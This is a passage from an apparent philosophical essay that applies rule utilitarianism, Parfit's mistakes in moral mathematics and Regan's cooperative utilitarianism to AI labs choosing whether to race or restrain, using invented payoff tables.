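"Always restrain" has a higher average than "always race", but this should not reassure a lab that knows it is the only follower. Hooker and Fletcher object that one exceptional value can distort the average. In their example, one code is worth 100 at each of three levels of acceptance, while another is worth 323 at full acceptance and −10 at the other two. The second code wins by 101 to 100, although it is much worse at two of the three levels. The same could happen with labs. If restraint by all three were worth 20 and restraint by only one or two were worth nothing, "always restrain" would average 6.25 and still beat "always race". If one lab was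 certain never to restrain, "always restrain" would win because of an outcome that could not occur.

In the table, the conditional rule does at least as well as each of the others whatever the number of followers, so it ties or beats them however the rows are weighted. Ridge suggests that people may sometimes be able to see that one code is better at almost every level of acceptance without doing the sums.

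### What the condition should refer to

The average of 6.75 depends on the assumption that two or three followers of the conditional rule will all restrain. But if "will" in the rule refers to what the other labs actually do, the followers could also all race without breaking it, just as labs that each promised to restrain once another lab does could all race without breaking their promise. The values for two and three followers could then both be 5, which would lower the average to 5.

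The philosopher Holly Smith, in *Measuring the Consequences of Rules*, raises this problem against Ridge, Hooker and a version of rule utilitarianism she devised. Three factories stand on a river that stays healthy if no more than one of them discharges waste into it. Burning the waste instead costs more. Under her sample code, a factory should burn its waste if exactly one of the other two is discharging, and should otherwise discharge. All three comply if they all discharge, which pollutes the river, but they also comply if two burn their waste and one discharges, which keeps it healthy. The code therefore has no definite value even when everyone accepts it, and without definite values there is no average to compare.

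Smith's own version scores each code by its result at whatever level of acceptance makes that result best. For the labs, this would not decide between "always restrain" and the conditional rule, because both reach 10 with three followers. She argues that her version also fails if its rules depend on what others contribute.

In his work on conditional lists, Regan observes that the instruction "push if the other pushes, and otherwise don't" is just act utilitarianism written as a list. If the condition in the labs' rule refers to conduct, that rule is also just act utilitarianism, so the repair leaves each lab choosing its best response to what the others do, as before.

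Changing the rule to "restrain if at least one other lab accepts this rule, and otherwise race" avoids this. A lone follower races, which leaves the value at 5. Two followers must both restrain, even if both have been racing until now, because each meets the other's condition by accepting the rule. The values are then definitely 5, 5, 7 and 10, with an average of 6.75. This condition is closer to the ones Ridge suggests, which refer to how many people accept the rules.

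The rule still needs one amendment, because a lab may restrain for reasons unrelated to the rule. If a court order has stopped B's training runs and C is racing, A should restrain too, because doing so raises the value from 2 to 7, even though B has not accepted any rule. A therefore needs to know which labs are willing to act together and what the others will do. Regan's own theory takes both into account.

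## Whether a lab is responsible for harm that would happen anyway

A lab that races because its rivals are racing can defend itself by saying, "If we did not build it, someone else would." This excuse combines a prediction that the harm will happen whatever the lab does with an inference that the lab therefore does nothing wrong by taking part. In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit discussed five "mistakes in moral mathematics" that bear on both. The first is crediting each member of a group with a share of what the group does. The others are ignoring the effects of sets of acts, small chances, small effects on large numbers of people, and imperceptible effects on large numbers of people. Not all of these mistakes count against the excuse. Correcting the first helps it, and Parfit later decided that the second was not a mistake. The lab examples here and their numbers are invented.

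### Dividing the harm among the labs

One natural reply to the excuse is that each of three racing labs is responsible for a third of the harm, even if the other two would have caused all of it. This reply relies on the *share-of-the-total view*. *The Second Mistake in Moral Mathematics* (Petersson 2004) describes the rescue case that Parfit used against this view. Someone can either join three others in saving a hundred miners or save ten other people alone. If she doesn't join the three, a fifth person will take her place. She should save the ten, because the miners will survive either way, so "someone else would do it" is a good reason not to join. The share-of-the-total view favors joining, because it credits her with a quarter of the hundred lives, or 25, instead of 10.

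Regan makes the same point with two versions of his 100-agent example. A joint benefit requires at least 60 participants, and anyone who stays out produces a benefit of 1 alone. Jones, one of the agents, must decide what to do and cannot influence the others.

| | 99 others take part | 59 others take part |
|---|---|---|
| Joint benefit if at least 60 take part | 110 | 50 |
| Jones's share if he joins | 1.1 | 0.83 |
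| What Jones produces if he stays out | 1 | 1 |
| Choice that earns Jones more credit | Join | Stay out |
| Change in the total if he joins | −1 | +49 |

On the share view, Jones should join when he is the hundredth agent, although the others have already secured the benefit, but stay out when he is the sixtieth and the only one still needed. A lab would make the first error if it helped fund a testing institute that its rivals already funded in full, when it could have fixed a weakness in its own models. It would make the second if it thought its share of the credit seemed too small and so refused to be the last lab needed for a pause.

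Peter Singer worried that if a benefit isn't divided into shares, it might be unconnected with anyone's actions. Regan replies that it is still connected with the actions of all the participants together, and that nobody needs to divide it up. An agent can consider how the world would go after each available act and choose the one with the best outcome.

The differences that individuals make need not add up to the total. *Everyone's Making This Obvious Mistake All The Time*, a blog post, gives the example of a debate decided by three judges. If two of them vote for the winner, each of those votes made the whole difference, and so did the winner's own performance. Similarly, if a catastrophe will happen only if labs A and B both race, either can prevent all of it by not racing, so neither can claim to be only half responsible. But if A's exit would not have reduced the harm at all, a critic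 who gives up the view that responsibility divides into shares can no longer hold A responsible for a fraction of the harm.

### Small chances and small effects

In many cases a lab's exit would have changed something, but the lab treats the change as too small to count. People often reason this way about voting, because one vote is very unlikely to decide an election. Parfit's answer, as Chappell (2021) explains in *Parfit's Ethics*, is that even a tiny chance can matter a great deal if enough people are affected. A nuclear precaution may be worth taking even if it lowers the risk of a disaster by only a fraction of a percentage point.

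Suppose, purely as an illustration, that the risk of an AI catastrophe that would kill a million people is 5 per cent if a lab keeps racing and 4.9 per cent if it leaves. Since 98 per cent of the risk would remain without the lab, its managers could say, almost truthfully, that their rivals would impose the danger anyway. But the 0.1 percentage points that the lab adds still amount to

0.001 × 1,000,000 = 1,000 expected deaths.

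The same calculation can also support staying in the race. If the lab's leaving would raise the risk to 5.1 per cent, it would add 1,000 expected deaths.

Small but certain effects add up in the same way. In the Commuter's Dilemma, another of Parfit's examples, each driver wastes a trivial amount of every other driver's time. A driver who delays 3,600 people by one second each wastes an hour in total. Suppose one lab's model produces enough spam to waste one minute a year for each of 100 million people, on top of what its rivals' models waste. Nobody would complain about a minute, but the total is about 190 years of people's time.

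In Parfit's Harmless Torturers example, a thousand torturers each press a button, and each press increases the pain of a thousand victims by an amount that none of them can notice. Together, the presses leave every victim in severe pain. Chappell points out that each press adds, on average, a thousandth of that pain to each of a thousand victims, which is as much in total as fully torturing one person.

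One could object that pain cannot get worse unless the sufferer notices. Chappell replies that if every step felt exactly like the one before, the last would feel like the first, which it clearly does not. Shrader-Frechette (1987), in *Parfit and Mistakes in Moral Mathematics*, accepts that there are no imperceptible changes in pain, but thinks the torturers do harm anyway, because each press may have a measurable physical effect or make later pain more likely. Either answer would apply to labs that run gas turbines near the same city. Residents might not notice the pollution from any one lab, but each lab would still add to the illness there.

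In his 1988 manuscript, Parfit suggests imagining the whole effect of an act concentrated on one person. In what he calls the "Bad Old Days", each torturer inflicted all his pain on a single victim. Each now spreads the same pain over a thousand victims, which makes his act no better. Parfit also imagines a torturer's nephew who presses the button on the torture machines once, when they are already half primed. The nephew's act has the same effect whether other torturers or a flash of lightning primed the machines, and Parfit thinks it is wrong in both cases. By the same reasoning, the harm a lab adds counts just as much when rival companies, rather than nature, are responsible for the rest.

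These arguments apply only when the lab adds to the total harm. Parfit describes helpers who pour pints of water into a cart for wounded men in a desert. Each pint gives every man a tiny amount more, so each helper has a reason to contribute. But if the cart is already full, adding another pint just makes a pint overflow. The excuse that the harm would happen anyway is most plausible for labs whose contribution likewise leaves the total unchanged.

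### The two gunmen

Harm is *overdetermined* when it would have occurred even if any one of the contributors had acted otherwise. In Parfit's example, two men shoot him at the same moment, and either shot alone would have killed him. Each man can truthfully say that Parfit would have died anyway, but it is hard to believe that neither did anything wrong.

Parfit argued in 1984 that an act can be wrong because it is one of a set of acts that together harm people, even if the act harms nobody by itself. The group that does the harm is the smallest group such that, if all its members had acted differently, the victims would not have been harmed. Both gunmen belong to this group, so both act wrongly. Anyone who considers only the effects of each shot makes the second mistake. Two labs would likewise both act wrongly, on this account, if they released models on the same day, each model could give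 a terrorist everything needed for an attack, and the terrorist would have used either.

Chappell shows that whether the principle counts a killing as wrong can depend on whether the killer acts only because someone else is about to kill the victim. Suppose Sam is about to kill a man, and Jane can save another innocent person only by killing the same man first. If Jane would have killed him even if Sam had not been about to, she and Sam both act wrongly. If she kills him only because Sam was about to, only Sam acts wrongly, because he alone could have prevented the death by acting differently.

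A lab might say that it is like Jane, since it races only because its rivals do and it hopes to make the result safer. This is true only if it would stop if they stopped. But if two labs are both like this, and each would notice in time that the other had stopped, either could have ended the race by leaving, so neither could say that the harm would have happened anyway.

### Parfit's change of mind

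In *What We Together Do*, Parfit withdrew his verdict on the gunmen. He had claimed that people must consider the effects of what they do together, but now wrote that "we never need to appeal to these effects". The manuscript is an unfinished draft and is roughest from the discussion of the gunmen onwards, where part of his argument appears only in a short outline of a missing section. It is therefore weaker evidence of his settled view than the book, although its arguments can be judged on their merits.

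He pictures agents on a map where higher ground means a better outcome. An agent on a slope can reach higher ground by changing his own act. In a *flat valley*, changing it alone makes no difference, and on a *lower peak* it makes things worse. In both of these positions, agents can still reach higher ground if they move together. For two labs that are both racing, the positions might look like this:

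| Position | Both race | One restrains | Both restrain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slope | 6 | 8 | 10 |
| Flat valley | 6 | 6 | 10 |
| Lower peak | 6 | 0 | 10 |

On a slope, it is false that the harm would happen anyway, because either lab could improve the outcome alone. The gunmen are in a flat valley, while Whiff and Poof are on a lower peak when neither pushes. Parfit had treated the two cases as different kinds of problem, but came to think that act consequentialism could deal with both. In a flat valley, a lab that restrains itself cannot make things worse, and will make them better if the other lab does the same. It should therefore restrain itself if there is any chance that the other will.

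This argument works only if restraint by one lab alone loses nothing. Parfit notes that even a small loss turns a flat valley into a lower peak. Suppose restraint by one lab alone lowers the value from 6 to 5.5, perhaps because it delays useful medicines, and restraint by both is still worth 10. If *q* is the chance that the other lab restrains, the expected value is 5.5 + 4.5*q* for restraining and 6 − 0.5*q* for racing, so restraint is better when *q* is above 0.1. On these numbers, "We probably can't make a difference" is still a poor excuse, but a lab almost certain that its rival would race could reasonably race too.

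Parfit still held that the gunmen together act wrongly, but he no longer thought this meant that each does. He argued that, in the morally relevant sense, an act harms someone only if it makes that person worse off, and neither shot did. What each man deserves blame for depends on what he intended and had reason to believe. If the men happened to fire at the same time, each acted wrongly in the ordinary sense because he expected to kill, and we can explain this without mentioning the group.

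The case is harder if each man knew that the other would shoot. Suppose they had agreed beforehand to shoot. When they made the agreement, the harm was not yet overdetermined, because neither would have fired without the other's agreement. Agreeing made it likely that the other would shoot, so it was wrong on ordinary act-consequentialist grounds. In the same way, two labs might agree to campaign together against a law that would have slowed them both. Once the law had failed, each could truthfully say that the other would race whatever it did. That might excuse its decision to keep racing, but it would not excuse the campaign that helped make the claim true.

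Parfit is less critical of men who made no agreement and are certain of each other's conduct, like the members of a firing squad. He says they may deserve blame for their motives, depending on the details. For instance, they might have been obeying orders, or each might have wanted to spare the other responsibility for the death. But on his new account, neither man's shot is objectively wrong. Many people will find this hard to accept, since the 1984 principle was attractive because it condemned each shot.

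His outline of the missing section gives another reason for abandoning that principle, which is that it is hard to say who belongs to the group. Behavior alone doesn't determine membership, because some people who act as the others do may have no effect. The helper who pours a pint into a full cart does what the useful helpers did, so excluding him requires asking what difference his pint made, which brings back the effects of single acts. A small company that trains an inferior copy of an existing model poses the same problem. It does the same kind of thing as the frontier labs, but to count it among those responsible for the race, one has to ask whether it adds to the danger.

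### Whether taking part matters in itself

In the later debate over Parfit's 1984 principle, Eggleston (2003) argues in *Does Participation Matter?* that Parfit was inconsistent about whether taking part matters when it makes no difference. Parfit's rejection of the share view suggests that the rescuer has no reason to join a team that can manage without her, but his verdict on the gunmen suggests that a redundant shot is wrong because of what the two men do together. Petersson replies that one can deny that joining the rescue is worth 25 lives and still give participation some smaller weight. This removes the contradiction but does not explain why participation should have any weight.

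The philosopher Frank Jackson argued that consequentialists have no reason to care who causes a harm that would happen anyway. As Petersson reports the argument, if one of two gunmen holds his fire, the other does all the killing, and if he shoots, they do it together, so the only difference is who does the killing. Eggleston replied that this difference might matter in judging people's conduct even if it does not make the outcome worse. Petersson rejects one of Eggleston's arguments for this, but is inclined to agree with him that Jackson assumes what he needs to prove. A consequentialist might be able to call an act wrong because it belongs to a set of acts with bad consequences.

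Petersson's own proposal focuses on the process that each act sets off. Each shot starts a chain of events that will kill the victim unless something else kills him first. He applies this to the collapse of the cod stock off Newfoundland. The crew of a trawler might truthfully say that the cod would have disappeared just as fast without their catch. If they belong to the group responsible, it is because their fishing tended to destroy the stock, not because they share a job or a union with the others. The proposal also offers an answer to the problem of membership, since it includes a lab that trains a dangerous system but excludes a company that sells the lab office furniture.

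Petersson claims only that someone can accept the 1984 principle without giving weight to mere participation, not that the principle is correct. He even doubts that the two shots together harm the victim in Parfit's sense, because if the men had not both fired, one of them might still have fired and killed the victim. The appeal to tendencies explains what a redundant shot has in common with an ordinary murder, but it leaves Jackson's main question open, because a consequentialist can still ask why a tendency to cause harm should count against an act that makes nothing worse.

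Shrader-Frechette's criticisms are more practical. She argues that Parfit's idealised examples hide the difficulty of deciding which acts belong to a harmful set and how much responsibility each person has. She adds that people can escape responsibility by claiming that the other acts needed to produce the harm have not happened or are unlikely. She cites the about 400,000 American servicemen exposed to fallout from nuclear tests between 1951 and 1962. When she wrote, courts had awarded benefits to only ten of them, because claimants struggled to prove that all the exposures needed to cause their injuries had occurred.

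Her solution is to count an increase in risk as a harmful effect of a single act. Scientists can estimate how much a dose of radiation raises the risk of cancer even when they cannot trace a particular cancer to it. This approach is much more useful for judging labs than asking who belongs to a guilty group. A lab that makes a catastrophe 0.1 percentage points more likely has done something harmful, whether or not the catastrophe happens. But her approach gives no reason to condemn a lab whose participation leaves the risk unchanged, so it has the same gap as Parfit's later view.

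The law sometimes fills this gap. Eggleston notes that under American tort law, each person who contributes to an indivisible harm such as a death can be liable for all of it, even if another cause would have been enough to produce it. In a 1948 case, two hunters fired at a quail and hit a third hunter. The court held both liable unless one could show that he had not caused the injury, because the victim could not prove whose shot had hit him. By contrast, in a Michigan case that Shrader-Frechette describes, the court divided liability for a harmful drug among its manufacturers according to their market shares. Rules like these may have good effects even if the share view is a bad guide to action. If every lab could avoid liability by pointing to the others, victims might get nothing and labs would have less reason to be careful.

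### If leaving would change the race

The claim that "someone else would build it" may be true only because "it" is vague. Petersson draws on the philosopher David Lewis's observation that ordinary language does not settle how much an event can change before it becomes a different event. If a gunman shoots a man who has already been fatally poisoned, the man would have died that evening anyway, but a few minutes later and from the poison. Similarly, a rival might build a similar system, but later or with different safeguards.

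The timing of a harm matters even if the harm is certain. In his 1988 manuscript, Parfit says that killing is wrong only if it shortens the victim's life. By that standard, if a catastrophe will kill a million people and a lab makes it happen a year earlier, the lab does enormous harm, because it takes a year of life from each of them. The extra year might also have given people time to prevent the catastrophe. But if the AI system would mostly do good, the lab has to count the harm of delaying its benefits.

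Safety can be a reason for a lab to stay, since leaving may increase the risk if a less careful company would take its place. But a lab that argues this is claiming that its participation improves the outcome, so it cannot consistently say that the same decision makes no difference. The claim also needs evidence, such as the comparison with competitors' safeguards that Anthropic's policy requires if the company relies on this argument when industry-wide risk is high.

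The effect of having one fewer competitor is harder to predict. The remaining labs might slow down, but the departing lab's staff and customers might also move to a rival and help it speed up. The lab therefore has to add up the effects. Suppose its exit would slow the field, lowering the risk of the million-death catastrophe by 0.3 percentage points, but would also give a careless rival more influence, raising the risk by 0.2 points. The net reduction of 0.1 points would again save 1,000 expected lives. If the two figures were reversed, leaving would cause 1,000 more expected deaths.

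The excuse that the harm would happen anyway is strongest when an equally careful company would immediately replace a lab that left the race, and no other lab would change course. The lab must also be nearly certain of this and must not have helped cause the situation. Act consequentialism then gives the lab no reason to leave on its own. But several labs in this position might still be able to prevent the harm by leaving together, and the excuse is not a reason against doing so.

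## Regan's theory: cooperate with whoever is cooperating

If several labs can prevent a harm only by acting together, each needs to know which others would act with it. Regan built cooperative utilitarianism around this problem. On his theory, each agent ought to cooperate, with whoever else is cooperating, in producing the best results possible given how the non-cooperators behave.

The theory differs from act consequentialism and from COP in how an agent should treat other people's conduct. An act consequentialist takes everyone else's conduct as given, which in Regan's view treats other people like the winds and the tides. A follower of COP acts as if everyone else were following it too. A lab that follows cooperative utilitarianism first identifies which of its rivals are willing to cooperate. It then takes the conduct of the unwilling labs as given and works out the best joint pattern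 of action for itself and the willing ones.

The economist Roy Harrod had suggested something similar in his article *Utilitarianism Revised*. Some practices, such as keeping promises, do a lot of good if nearly everyone follows them but may do little if few people do. For practices that are not widely followed, Harrod proposed a "second refinement" of utilitarianism, asking whether the practice would do enough good if only conscientious people followed it. The philosopher Jonathan Harrison dismissed this as either circular or self-contradictory. The worry is that a conscientious person needs to know who else is conscientious before deciding what to do, but whether the others count as conscientious depends on what they decide. Regan set out to show that the idea can work.

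### Three properties of a moral theory

For Regan, an agent *satisfies* a theory by doing what it requires, not merely by trying to. He uses this definition to state the two intuitions behind the debate as exact properties, and then adds a stronger property.

A theory has *PropAU*, named after act utilitarianism, if any agent who satisfies it produces the best results he can, given what everyone else does. It has *PropCOP* if, whenever everyone satisfies it, they produce the best results that any combination of their actions could. It is *adaptable* if the agents who satisfy it, however many there are, always produce the best results they can as a group, given what everyone else does.

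| Theory | PropAU | PropCOP | Adaptable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act consequentialism | Yes | No | No |
| COP | No | Yes | No |
| Barnes's rule: conform to any ideal set of rules | No | No | No |
| Do what would be best if everyone in the same position did it | No | No | No |
| Cooperative utilitarianism | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The fourth theory lacks PropAU because it requires Whiff to push even when Poof does not. It lacks PropCOP because it requires both agents to push even when it would be best if exactly one of them pushed.

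Adaptability is a stronger requirement than the other two properties combined. Suppose lab C will race whatever happens, while A and B satisfy a theory that has only PropAU and PropCOP. PropCOP guarantees nothing here, because C is not following the theory. PropAU guarantees only that A and B each do the best they can given what the other does. They meet that standard even if both race, which produces a value of 5. If the theory were adaptable, they would be certain to produce 7.

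Regan proves that any adaptable theory also has the other two properties. PropCOP follows because it covers the case where everyone satisfies the theory. PropAU follows because if any member of a group could have improved the result by changing only her own act, the group could have done better too. So when a group has produced the best result it could, each member has also done the best she could as an individual.

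### Why no rule about acts alone is adaptable

Most consequentialist theories select one or more of the acts open to an agent, and the agent satisfies the theory by doing any of the selected acts, for any reason. Regan calls these theories *exclusively act-oriented*. The 2010 blog post *Co-operative Utilitarianism* explains that, on such theories, agents choose between options that can be described without mentioning a motive, such as "push" or "not-push".

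Regan proves that no theory of this kind can be adaptable. His proof uses Whiff and Poof, but it also works for the two labs whose outcome is worth 10 if both show restraint, 6 if both race and 0 if only one shows restraint.

1. Suppose that some exclusively act-oriented theory is adaptable. It then has both PropAU and PropCOP.
2. Suppose that B races. A can produce 6 by racing but only 0 by restraining, so PropAU rules out restraining as a way for A to satisfy the theory.
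3. A must be able to satisfy the theory somehow, and racing is the only act left. Since only acts count, A satisfies the theory by racing, whatever its reasons.
4. By the same argument, B satisfies the theory by racing if A races.
5. So if both race, both satisfy the theory and the outcome is worth 6. But PropCOP requires 10, which is a contradiction.

The third step fails if the theory can require something besides the act. Regan shows that such a requirement is easy to add. A theory could tell Whiff and Poof each that, if the other does not push, he should not push either, but should think of a larger number than any the other thinks of. They cannot both do this, so they cannot both satisfy the theory without pushing. A similar rule for labs would be "if your rival races, race too, but publish a longer safety report than it does". Such rules are adaptable only because they arbitrarily disqualify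 one of the agents. An acceptable theory has to add a requirement that any number of agents can meet together and that leads them to the better pattern.

Even with an infallible method for finding the best act, two racing labs could each correctly conclude that they should keep racing.

The theorem also weakens a common way of arguing about consequentialism. Because every exclusively act-oriented theory will sometimes fail either the individual or the group, a critic cannot show that one theory is better than another just by describing a case in which the other gives a bad result.

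One could resist the theorem by denying that all the older theories were exclusively act-oriented, especially since Regan never gives a precise general definition of the term. In *Utilitarianism and Cooperation*, a critical notice of Regan's book, Sobel (1985) reports that Raymond Frey made this point about R. M. Hare's two-level utilitarianism, in which people mostly rely on ingrained principles and calculate consequences only when they need to. Sobel accepts that the theorem may not cover Hare's theory, but observes that the theory has neither PropAU nor PropCOP and was not meant to have them. Hare's theory is therefore not a counterexample to Regan's claim that the earlier theories all fail.

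### What it takes to cooperate

Regan also requires a way of deciding, which he explains by describing how cooperation can fail. In the simplest case, the partner is selfish. If lab B races for profit, lab A cannot cooperate with B, however well-meaning A is, and can only make the best of the situation.

A and B can also both do the right thing without cooperating. Suppose B restrains only because it wrongly thinks that a pause will raise its share price, and A finds out and restrains too. The outcome is worth 10, but the two have not cooperated, because B was not trying to achieve a shared aim. They also have not cooperated if B means well but wrongly thinks that the best pattern is for B alone to restrain. A can take advantage of this mistake by restraining as well, but B would disapprove if it knew that A was doing so.

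Agents who cooperate therefore need a shared aim, a correct understanding of what each joint pattern would produce, and correct beliefs about each other. Suppose A and B are both willing to cooperate and both understand the situation, but B wrongly thinks A regards B as selfish. B then expects A to race, so B races. B is mistaken about what A believes, not about what A wants. The same thing could happen if A were wrong about what B believes about A's beliefs, and so on without end.

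For Regan, it is enough that each agent has the right motive, understands the situation, knows that the others do too, and then does its part. An agent needs no further opinions about what the others believe, as long as it has no false ones, so nobody has to hold infinitely many beliefs. This seems about right for companies, since a board can decide that a rival is serious about restraint without a view on what the rival thinks the board thinks of it.

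Cooperation in Regan's sense does not require an agreement. If Whiff and Poof have no chance to talk but each is confident of the other's goodwill and good sense, they will both push, and Regan has no doubt that they are cooperating. An agreement is not sufficient either. It can help the parties rely on each other, but it works only if they do. By this standard, AI labs might already be cooperating without a joint statement, and signing one would not by itself count as cooperation.

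Regan, who was a singer, makes a similar point about rules. A choir can sound fairly good if the singers know their parts and mostly ignore one another, but it sounds its best only if they also listen to each other. He thinks people who treat a set of rules as the whole of morality are like singers who attend only to their own part.

Regan uses "cooperation" only for agents who share an aim. Some readers might prefer to call this "coordination", since people also speak of cooperation between prisoners with different aims who escape a prisoner's dilemma. Regan concedes that his sense of the word may be too narrow, but keeps it because "coordination" suggests that only the final acts matter. The restriction is important for labs because his theory does not explain how companies with different aims could reach a bargain.

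### The five steps

A moral theory has to guide each individual, even if nobody else is willing to cooperate. Regan gives each agent five steps to follow.

1. Be ready to take part in a joint attempt to produce the best results.
2. Identify the other cooperators, who are willing to take part, understand the situation and correctly identify the others who are willing.
3. Find out how everyone else is behaving, or how they would respond to what the cooperators do.
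4. Find the best joint pattern for the cooperators, given the conduct of the rest.
5. Do one's own part in that pattern.

The result for the three labs depends on who is willing.

| Cooperators | Conduct of the other labs | Best pattern for the cooperators | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B and C | (no other labs) | All restrain | 10 |
| A and B | C races | Both restrain | 7 |
| A | B and C race | A races | 5 |
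| A | A court order stops B, and C races | A restrains | 7 |

If A and B are the cooperators and C races, best response allows A and B either to both race or to both restrain, but Regan's theory requires them to choose the better of the two. The theory also easily handles the court-order case, which was a problem for the rule "restrain if at least one other lab accepts this rule", because A considers what B will do even though B is not a cooperator there.

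A lone cooperator does not have to sacrifice itself. If B and C are going to race, A's "group" consists only of A, and the best pattern for that group is to race. Regan calls this co-operating "with the empty class", which amounts to a best response to B and C. Under COP, by contrast, A would have to restrain alone.

The same holds in large groups. In one of Regan's examples, a lawn can stand about 100 crossings a year, but there are 1,000 occasions on which someone would benefit from walking across it. Suppose 500 selfish people will cross anyway, doing all the damage that walking can do. A cooperator will then cross too, because staying off no longer protects the lawn, while a person who asks "What if everyone did that?" will still stay off.

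But a lone cooperator must still take the first step and stay ready to cooperate. Regan quotes Colin Strang's example of a lifeboat that takes two people to launch. If only one person volunteers, he can only stand and wait, but he has done what anyone could ask of him. A lab in this position would keep looking for signs that a rival had become willing to cooperate, and would restrain itself once one had. A lab that raced for profit and never considered restraint would not satisfy the theory, even if its conduct looked the same.

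This allows criticism of individual labs when all three race, even though all three have acted rightly by the objective standard of act consequentialism. At most one of them can have satisfied Regan's theory, because any two that had satisfied it would have restrained together and produced 7. At least two labs must therefore have been unwilling to cooperate or made a mistake. If each lab says it would slow down if the others did, and all of them mean it, but none slows down, they have failed to recognise one another as willing. The theory faults each lab that made that mistake.

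To keep this advantage, Regan must require agents to actually go through the five steps, not just to do the act that the steps would have selected, because whether one lab goes through them affects what the other should do. Suppose that A and B in the two-lab case both race for profit. If A had gone through the steps, it would have found B unwilling and raced anyway, and the same is true of B. Each has therefore done what the steps would have selected, but the outcome is worth 6.

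### The charge of circularity

It is hard to say how an agent could complete the second step. To count as a cooperator, B must correctly identify the other cooperators, including A, but whether A is a cooperator depends partly on whether A correctly identifies B. If each could correctly classify the other as a non-cooperator, two labs willing to cooperate could both race and still satisfy the theory, so the theory would not be adaptable. Regan admits that his first argument for adaptability passes over this problem by a kind of sleight of hand, and he devotes a chapter to dealing with it.

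Regan begins with simple procedures and shows why they fail. Suppose that A and B are willing to cooperate and that C will race. Under one such procedure, each willing lab identifies the other, works out the best joint pattern and does its part. But B miscalculates, decides that it would be best for A alone to restrain, and races. A has followed the procedure perfectly, but it restrains alone and the outcome is worth 2.

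Having A check B's reasoning before acting does not solve the problem, because B might make its mistake during its own check, by wrongly deciding that A has miscalculated, and then race. If A has checked only B's earlier steps, A will again be the only one showing restraint. Adding another check would leave room for a mistake in that check, and so on without end. A check that also covered itself would be circular, because whether A should exclude B from the cooperators would depend on whether B was making a mistake at that same step, which would depend on whether A was.

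Regan's solution is a procedure he calls P. Each agent starts by presuming that all the others are cooperators, then removes any who will not act on their own conclusions. The agent finds out how those removed will behave and works out the best pattern for those who remain. It then checks the remaining agents' earlier steps for mistakes. If it finds any, it removes the agents who made them and repeats the calculation.

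If it finds no mistakes, the agent checks whether the other remaining agents are also about to stop deliberating. If any of them is repeating the steps, the agent repeats them too and removes any that are not. It acts only when all the remaining agents stop together.

Suppose B wrongly excludes A during its check and starts another round. A sees that B has not stopped, so it starts another round too. B's mistake is now in an earlier step, where A can find it. A excludes B and, because B and C will both race, races as well. The outcome is worth 5, which is the best A can do. If B had made no mistake, A and B would have stopped together and restrained, for a value of 7.

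This answers Harrison's charge, at least as a matter of logic. No agent has to know whether a step is correct to carry it out. One agent can remove another only for a mistake, so two agents who make no mistakes can never remove each other. In an appendix, Regan proves that the procedure always ends and that it is adaptable.

Oddly, once only agents who have made no mistakes are left, P does not settle when they should stop. A should stop if B stops and continue if B continues, and the same is true for B. Regan compares this with act consequentialism, which Whiff and Poof can satisfy either by both pushing or by both not pushing. Unlike Whiff and Poof, A and B do equally well whichever round of P they stop at, as long as they stop together.

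The procedure also changes what a lab has to know about its willing rivals. While a best responder needs to know what each rival will do, a cooperator needs to know only that the other cooperators are reasoning correctly and will act on their conclusions, which it can then work out for itself. This improves on the circular forecasting that made best response hard to apply, although finding out whether a rival is reliable in this way may be no easier than predicting its conduct.

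### Using the theory in practice

No company could carry out P, since it would need correct beliefs about every step of its rivals' reasoning. Regan offers P as proof that the theory is coherent and does not recommend that anyone try to carry it out. He suggests that in practice people should look for others who are willing to cooperate, judge what the rest will do, choose the best pattern of action for the willing, and act. In larger groups, they can estimate how many people of each kind are willing without identifying them individually.

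This is almost the same as the simple procedure that left A restraining alone after B's miscalculation, so it does not guarantee the best result. Regan says that agents should use a closer approximation if they have relevant information, such as knowing that a willing partner misunderstands the situation. With only three labs, it would be worth checking carefully that a willing rival had reached the same conclusion, since a mistake could leave the value at 2, lower than in a full race.

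Cooperators also need some way to choose between equally good patterns. Suppose that two cooperating labs can each lend staff to an outside testing body. The result is worth 4 if exactly one does, because the other can then use its staff elsewhere, 3 if both do and 0 if neither does. If they cannot communicate and each decides by tossing a coin, the expected value is 2.75. They could do better by both lending staff, for a certain 3. But Regan shows that agents in such a case do better still if each lends staff with a probability of 4/5. The chance that both do so is then 0.64 and the chance that exactly one does is 0.32, which gives

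0.64 × 3 + 0.32 × 4 = 3.2.

Labs that can talk to each other could simply decide which of them will help and get the full 4.

One might also object that a moral theory should not require correct beliefs, since people often lack the evidence for them. Regan replies that every objective theory has this problem, because an act consequentialist may also be unable to tell which act is best. In both cases the agent *could* do what the theory requires if he knew what it was.

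Regan admits that this reply does not cover every case. Suppose B becomes willing to restrain itself if A doubts it, to prove A wrong, but races if A trusts it, to take the lead. Whatever A believes about B's willingness will be false, so A cannot satisfy the theory. Regan regards such cases as rare and considers excluding agents like B from the cooperators, but he worries that this would be unfair to someone who turned out to be cooperative. That worry seems smaller for labs, since a company that races whenever its rivals trust it is a poor partner in restraint.

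### The side effects of the procedure

Regan admits a more general defect. His definition of adaptability counts the consequences of the acts that agents choose, but not any other consequences of how they choose them. This does not matter for theories that require only acts, but his own theory requires a way of deciding, and deciding that way might itself do harm.

His example is a mad telepath who will blow up Macy's, the New York department store, if he detects Whiff following cooperative utilitarianism. Whiff obviously should not follow it then. A more ordinary side effect is that the procedure takes time and effort. If A and B are the only willing labs, restraining together raises the value from 5 to 7. If finding each other did more than 2 units of harm, for instance by delaying urgent safety work, they would have done better not to look for each other.

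Whiff would not avoid this difficulty by first applying the theory to the question of *how* to decide about the button. Under the theory, he should then decide in some other way if a telepath objects to the five steps. But the telepath might also object to his applying the theory to that question, and the same difficulty would arise for any earlier question.

Regan concludes that no consequentialist theory can be perfect. A theory that requires only acts cannot be adaptable, and if it requires anything more, doing the extra thing could cause a disaster in some situation. He still thinks his theory comes closer than the others, because situations like his example of the mad telepath are rare and the benefits of coordination usually outweigh the drawbacks of following the theory.

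The claim about effort is less secure for labs. In assessing the theory itself, Regan counts only the effort of holding the required beliefs, which is tiny, and leaves out the effort of finding out what to believe. For a lab, finding out would be the main burden. It might have to show rivals its own training records to see theirs, which could reveal methods that help everyone go faster. Regan's simplified procedure would be less burdensome, but it would protect less against mistakes about who is willing to cooperate.

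### Whether the theory improves on best response

Reviewers of the book included Sumner (1982), in *Utilitarianism Reformed*, David Copp, in *The Philosophical Review* in 1983, and Sobel, whose objection bears directly on the choice facing labs. Sobel thinks that, for any agent in any situation, the acts that satisfy act consequentialism are the same ones the agent could do in satisfying cooperative utilitarianism. If so, he argues, one cannot prefer cooperative utilitarianism because it solves coordination problems that act consequentialism has trouble with.

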